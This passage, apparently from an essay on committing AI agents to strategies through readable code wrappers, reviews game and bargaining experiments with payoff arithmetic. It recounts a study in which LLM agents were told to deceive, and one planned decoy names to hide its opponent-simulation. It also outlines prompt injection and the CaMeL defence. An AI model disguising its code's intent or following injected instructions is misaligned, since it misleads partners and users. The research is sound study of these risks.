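Suppose a firm's agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once with each of many partners. Without a wrapper, both sides defect and the firm gets P = 1. The firm then commits to a wrapper that cooperates with partners who have bound themselves to cooperate in return, and defects on everyone else. A share m of partners read the wrapper and respond by cooperating. The firm gets R = 3 from them and still gets 1 from the others, so its average gain per encounter is

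m(R − P) = 2m.

The performance loss, L, is the average amount per encounter that the firm forgoes because the code makes worse choices than the network would have made. Wrapping is worthwhile when L is less than 2m. That threshold is 0.2 if one partner in ten responds and 1 if half of them do. Only partners who cooperate because of the wrapper count towards m, which excludes old customers who would have cooperated anyway.

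The same rule applies to each further choice. Moving it into the code pays if the extra 2m exceeds the extra L. With some invented numbers:

| What the code decides | m | Gain (2m) | Loss (L) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether to cooperate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Also how to read the partner's documents | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Also all terms and messages | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

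This firm should stop at the third row. The last step closes another leak, but it attracts few new partners and costs a lot.

A firm can also lower L by letting the network decide wherever the promise doesn't apply, as `list_wrapper` does with strangers. The code only has to limit how often the program cooperates with defectors, so that defecting doesn't earn more than mutual cooperation. If it acts on the model's "cooperate" only 40% of the time and otherwise defects, a defector gets at most 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6 on average, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The firm still earns part of what its network could gain by recognising unfamiliar cooperators.

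### Strategies written entirely as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares strategies that consist entirely of code with neural networks. The researchers started from a standard method for finding strong strategies in competitive games. It keeps a pool of strategies, finds an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a neural network to beat that mixture, adds the network to the pool and repeats. They replaced the training step with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the opposing programs or summaries of them and writes a Python program to beat them. In one version, the model could revise a losing program up to ten times. In another, a system called AlphaEvolve had the model produce many variants and build on the best ones.

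One of the two test games was rock-paper-scissors, played in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written programs from old competitions. The table gives throws won minus throws lost.

| Player | Average over the 43 opponents | Against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, revised up to ten times | +160 | −38 |
| Programs, AlphaEvolve | +51 | −25 |
| Neural networks from the standard method | −109 | −423 |
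| Language model choosing every throw (27 billion parameters) | +193 | −67 |
| Language model choosing every throw (70 billion, earlier study) | +201 | −46 |

The programs easily beat the neural networks, but the networks are a weak benchmark because they lost by 109, while a player that throws at random breaks even on average. The language models that chose every throw are a better benchmark. The smaller one finished about 33 throws further ahead than the revised programs, or 0.03 per throw, though its result against its worst opponent was worse than theirs. It also needed 1,000 model calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

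The other game was 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker with six cards. The AlphaEvolve programs won 49 on average, and the neural networks won 13. A strategy computed to be nearly unbeatable won 40. The programs did better than that strategy because they adapted to weak opponents. Against an opponent that always calls, they won 110 and the nearly unbeatable strategy won 62. But the test had only three opponents, and two of them followed a trivial rule.

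Both games are zero-sum, so no response to the code can benefit both sides. The experiments therefore provide evidence about L but not about m. None of the test opponents read the programs either. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that can read a program without private random numbers can predict every throw and win them all. When Hennes and colleagues gave the model no information about its opponents, its programs still averaged +135 but lost by 614 to the opponent they did worst against. A firm that publishes a fixed program runs a similar risk, because others can take their time looking for its weakness.

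Some of the programs are also easier to predict from their code than others. The best rock-paper-scissors program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent and weights each by the fifth power of its score. A reader can follow each line, but would have to run the program on the first 699 throws to know the 700th. The best poker program estimates how often the opponent folds and how likely its own hand is to win, then uses both to calculate the expected profit of a raise. A reader can see from that formula alone that the program will stop bluffing against an opponent who never folds. A wrapper needs code like the poker program's, because its partners have to know in advance what it will do.

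Lin and colleagues tested programs in games where both players get the same payoff. A language model, o4-mini, writes one player's program in response to the other's code, then revises it using error messages and game results. In one small game, both players get 11 if both choose their first action, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, so a player who can't predict the other might well avoid the first action. The programs settled on the first action immediately, and also found the best outcome in two other small games.

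They did less well in a grid world where two players have to stand next to an item of food and pick it up together. Results varied widely and got worse in the later steps. The study includes no neural network for comparison, so it doesn't show how much performance was lost by using code instead. The players also had no reason to mislead each other, so reading the other's program was much safer than it would be in a negotiation.

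### Models that write and rewrite the programs

The agents in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* have conflicting interests. Two agents running on the language model Kimi K2 each write a Python program, and the programs play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code. Between matches, the agents review the results and each other's code and write new programs, for ten matches in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where it helped. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that cost the other player points.

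The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't score much better than the agents they played. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defensive programs and lost only moderately to the other two types. In a simulated population where higher-scoring types become more common, the plain score-maximizers took over in the coin game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

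One deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move in the coin game and hide that it was doing so. Its plan called for a decoy function named `naive_greedy_move` and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it submitted had neither, only bland function names, and a reader who followed the logic would have seen it simulating the opponent's reply. A more careful programmer might have hidden the simulation better, so a partner shouldn't trust a program's description of itself.

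Misleading names may not fool good readers. In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 Prisoner's Dilemma strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. Nobody wrote these strategies to mislead a reader, so models could be less accurate on code meant to deceive them.

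Reading errors reduce m. If half of a firm's partners check its wrapper, and each recognises it as cooperative 88% of the time, m falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and the gain per encounter falls from 1 to 0.88.

In these experiments, the network still makes the strategic choices, because it picks a new program after every match. From the second match on, a language model judge found no link between the new program and the opponent's previous one in only 9.9% of cases. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less after that, when the agents relied more on the record of past play. Each program committed its agent for only one match, so an agent could replace a cooperative program as soon as its opponent had adapted to it.

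A firm could keep some of this flexibility by letting the network propose a new wrapper now and then, while keeping each one in force for a fixed period. Suppose a partner must spend 5 on its own systems before it can cooperate, then gains 2 per deal. It needs three deals under the same wrapper to come out ahead, so it won't cooperate with a firm that may change its wrapper after two. But long periods are a disadvantage if the market moves quickly. If L starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 with each deal since the last rewrite, it averages 0.45 over ten deals, and the wrapper is worth using only if m exceeds 0.225.

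Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried to avoid the fragility of Tennenholtz's copy check. They had DeepSeek-V3 write each program in a pair separately, with instructions to cooperate with similar code. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the experiment included no program designed to exploit them, and its instructions suggested that a program might cooperate with very short opponents, even though a program that always defects can be one line long.

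### Code sets the price and the model writes the words

A wrapper can also take over a single strategic choice and leave the rest of the conversation to the network. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia et al., 2024) tests this with OG-Narrator, a method in which a simple program generates the buyer's price offers and a language model puts them into words. The paper reports that buyers closed a deal in about 89% of negotiations, up from 27% when the model also chose the prices.

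A later test was less favourable. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025) had five models buy from a seller that ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared OG-Narrator with ReAct, a simple method in which the model reasons before each message and chooses its own offers. They scored each buyer on how cheaply it bought and how closely the purchase matched what it wanted, with weights fitted to the judgments of 20 people.

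| Buyer | One product: model sets offers | One product: code sets offers | Several products: model sets offers | Several products: code sets offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.120 | 1.094 | 1.045 | 1.478 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.393 | 1.036 | 1.493 | 1.281 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.030 | 1.157 | 1.119 | 1.346 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.708 | 1.197 | 1.638 | 1.544 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.345 | 0.689 | 1.506 | 1.422 |

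The code did worse in seven of the ten comparisons. It helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which scored lowest on their own, in three cases out of four, but hurt the other three models in all six. Five models are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the code replaces poor judgment in weak bargainers and good judgment in strong ones. L would then grow as networks get better at bargaining. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that merely prompting the ReAct buyer to reason about its opponent substantially improved its results, which also raises the standard code has to meet.

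Oh and colleagues blame the rigid offers, which start at half the buyer's budget and rise by the same amount each time. If the budget is $500, the seller's cost is $400, and the offers start at $250 and rise by $25, the first six offers are below the seller's cost. A seller who gives up after five leaves without a deal, although any price between $400 and $500 would have suited both sides. A model can adapt its offers. In one of their examples, the buyer sees that the seller has come down by only $50, raises its estimate of the seller's cost from $300 to $350 and bargains accordingly.

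The seller in this test saw the buyer's messages and offers, but not the program behind them. Committing to a rule helps only if the other side knows about it, as Schelling's example of the house buyer shows. The buyers who used OG-Narrator therefore had all the disadvantages of a fixed rule without the benefit of a commitment.

Code can be less rigid than this. The sensor buyer's dollar-for-dollar rule also adapts to the seller, but it may need a model to read the seller's price. A rule that responds to more facts loses less through rigidity, but unless ordinary code can check those facts, the commitment can leak through reports of them.

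Moving some choices into the program has no downside. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller using an untrained 30-billion-parameter language model sold below its own cost in 14.8% of negotiations. Reinforcement learning reduced that figure to 0.0% without any added code, and raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 35.5% to 82.8%. Training therefore improved the offers, but the test doesn't establish that it eliminated sales below cost. The standard errors imply about 250 test negotiations, and a seller that made this mistake 1% of the time would have about an 8% chance of avoiding it in all of them. A line of code that rejects any price below cost rules the mistake out completely. Like a shield, it leaves the model free to choose any other price, and the seller gives up no deal it would have wanted.

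### A fixed plan and a separate reader

An agent that reads emails and web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, an attack known as prompt injection. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with this by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the steps, such as finding an invoice, extracting the account number and paying the bill.
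2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the values that the program asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those origins against a security policy. It might refuse to pay an account number from an email unless the user confirms it.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without its protection. Part of the gap comes from the design. If a user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the first model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to see the email.

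CaMeL protects the agent's owner and makes no promise to another party, but the figures give a rough idea of how much a wrapper might lose by using a fixed program. If every failed task forfeited a cooperative deal worth 3, losing 7 tasks in 100 would make L 0.21, and the wrapper would be worth using once m exceeded 0.105. The second model can still misread the account number, so this design still allows false reports.

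### Do readable programs have to perform worse?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She expects this in other cases too, because if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

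Negotiation differs from this because the inputs are often raw text, and identifying the meaningful features is most of the work. The other side also adapts. A defendant can't change his age to suit a published rule, but a negotiator that has read a rule can reword its messages to get the best result from it.

The game experiments don't settle the matter. Readable programs beat the neural networks in Leduc poker, but Hennes and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would scale to games as complex as Stratego or StarCraft, where neural versions of the same method have done best. A description of the situation and the opponents' strategies might not fit into the language model's input. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may well write better programs, but they probably also play better when they choose each move themselves.

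For a wrapper, the size of L depends on which choice the firm moves into code. Whether to cooperate may depend on a few facts that code can check, such as a signature, a deposit or a place on a list. This is close to Rudin's case, so L should be small. Finding the best of a million possible contracts is closer to StarCraft, so L may be larger.

Even short code can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot, a program only a few lines long, does when it meets its own copy. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% of them wrongly guessed that it defects. A firm that wants partners to respond to its wrapper should therefore publish the code and explain what it implies.

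### Incentives to be readable

The share m depends partly on other agents' programs, some of which reward agents that are easy to read. DupocBot, for example, rewards only cooperation it can verify, so an opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets nothing, as Critch and colleagues point out. DupocBot also cooperates with agents that always reward easily verified cooperation, which gives others a reason to adopt the same policy.

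The break-even rule implies that such a policy can spread only once enough agents use it. Suppose a share x of all agents are readable, cooperate with each other and defect on everyone else, and that being readable lowers their payoff by L per encounter. They average 1 + 2x − L, while the other agents defect on everyone and get 1. Readable agents do better if x exceeds L/2. With L = 0.3, they must exceed 15% of the population. Below that share they die out, and above it they spread until everyone is readable. A group of firms that adopted wrappers together could start above the threshold, even if no firm would gain by adopting them alone.

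Critch and colleagues leave open the conditions under which a population containing DupocBots would evolve this way. The simulated populations of Duclaux and colleagues ended in full cooperation when programs were fully transparent, but the simulations did not penalize programs for being readable.

Reading a program can also take a lot of computation. Searching for a proof by trying every possible string takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues note that the search would take a tiny fraction of a second if the right proof were the first string on the list. The owner of a wrapper could therefore write the proof and publish it with the code, so that a partner only has to check it.

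Being readable can also backfire. Two CupodBots, which cooperate unless they can prove that the opponent will defect, cooperate with each other when their proof limit is very small, because neither can prove anything. With a large enough limit, Löb's theorem implies that each finds a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. Critch and colleagues think the same could happen to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. They suggest that an institution that expects to reveal its inner workings should first adopt a policy more like DupocBot's.
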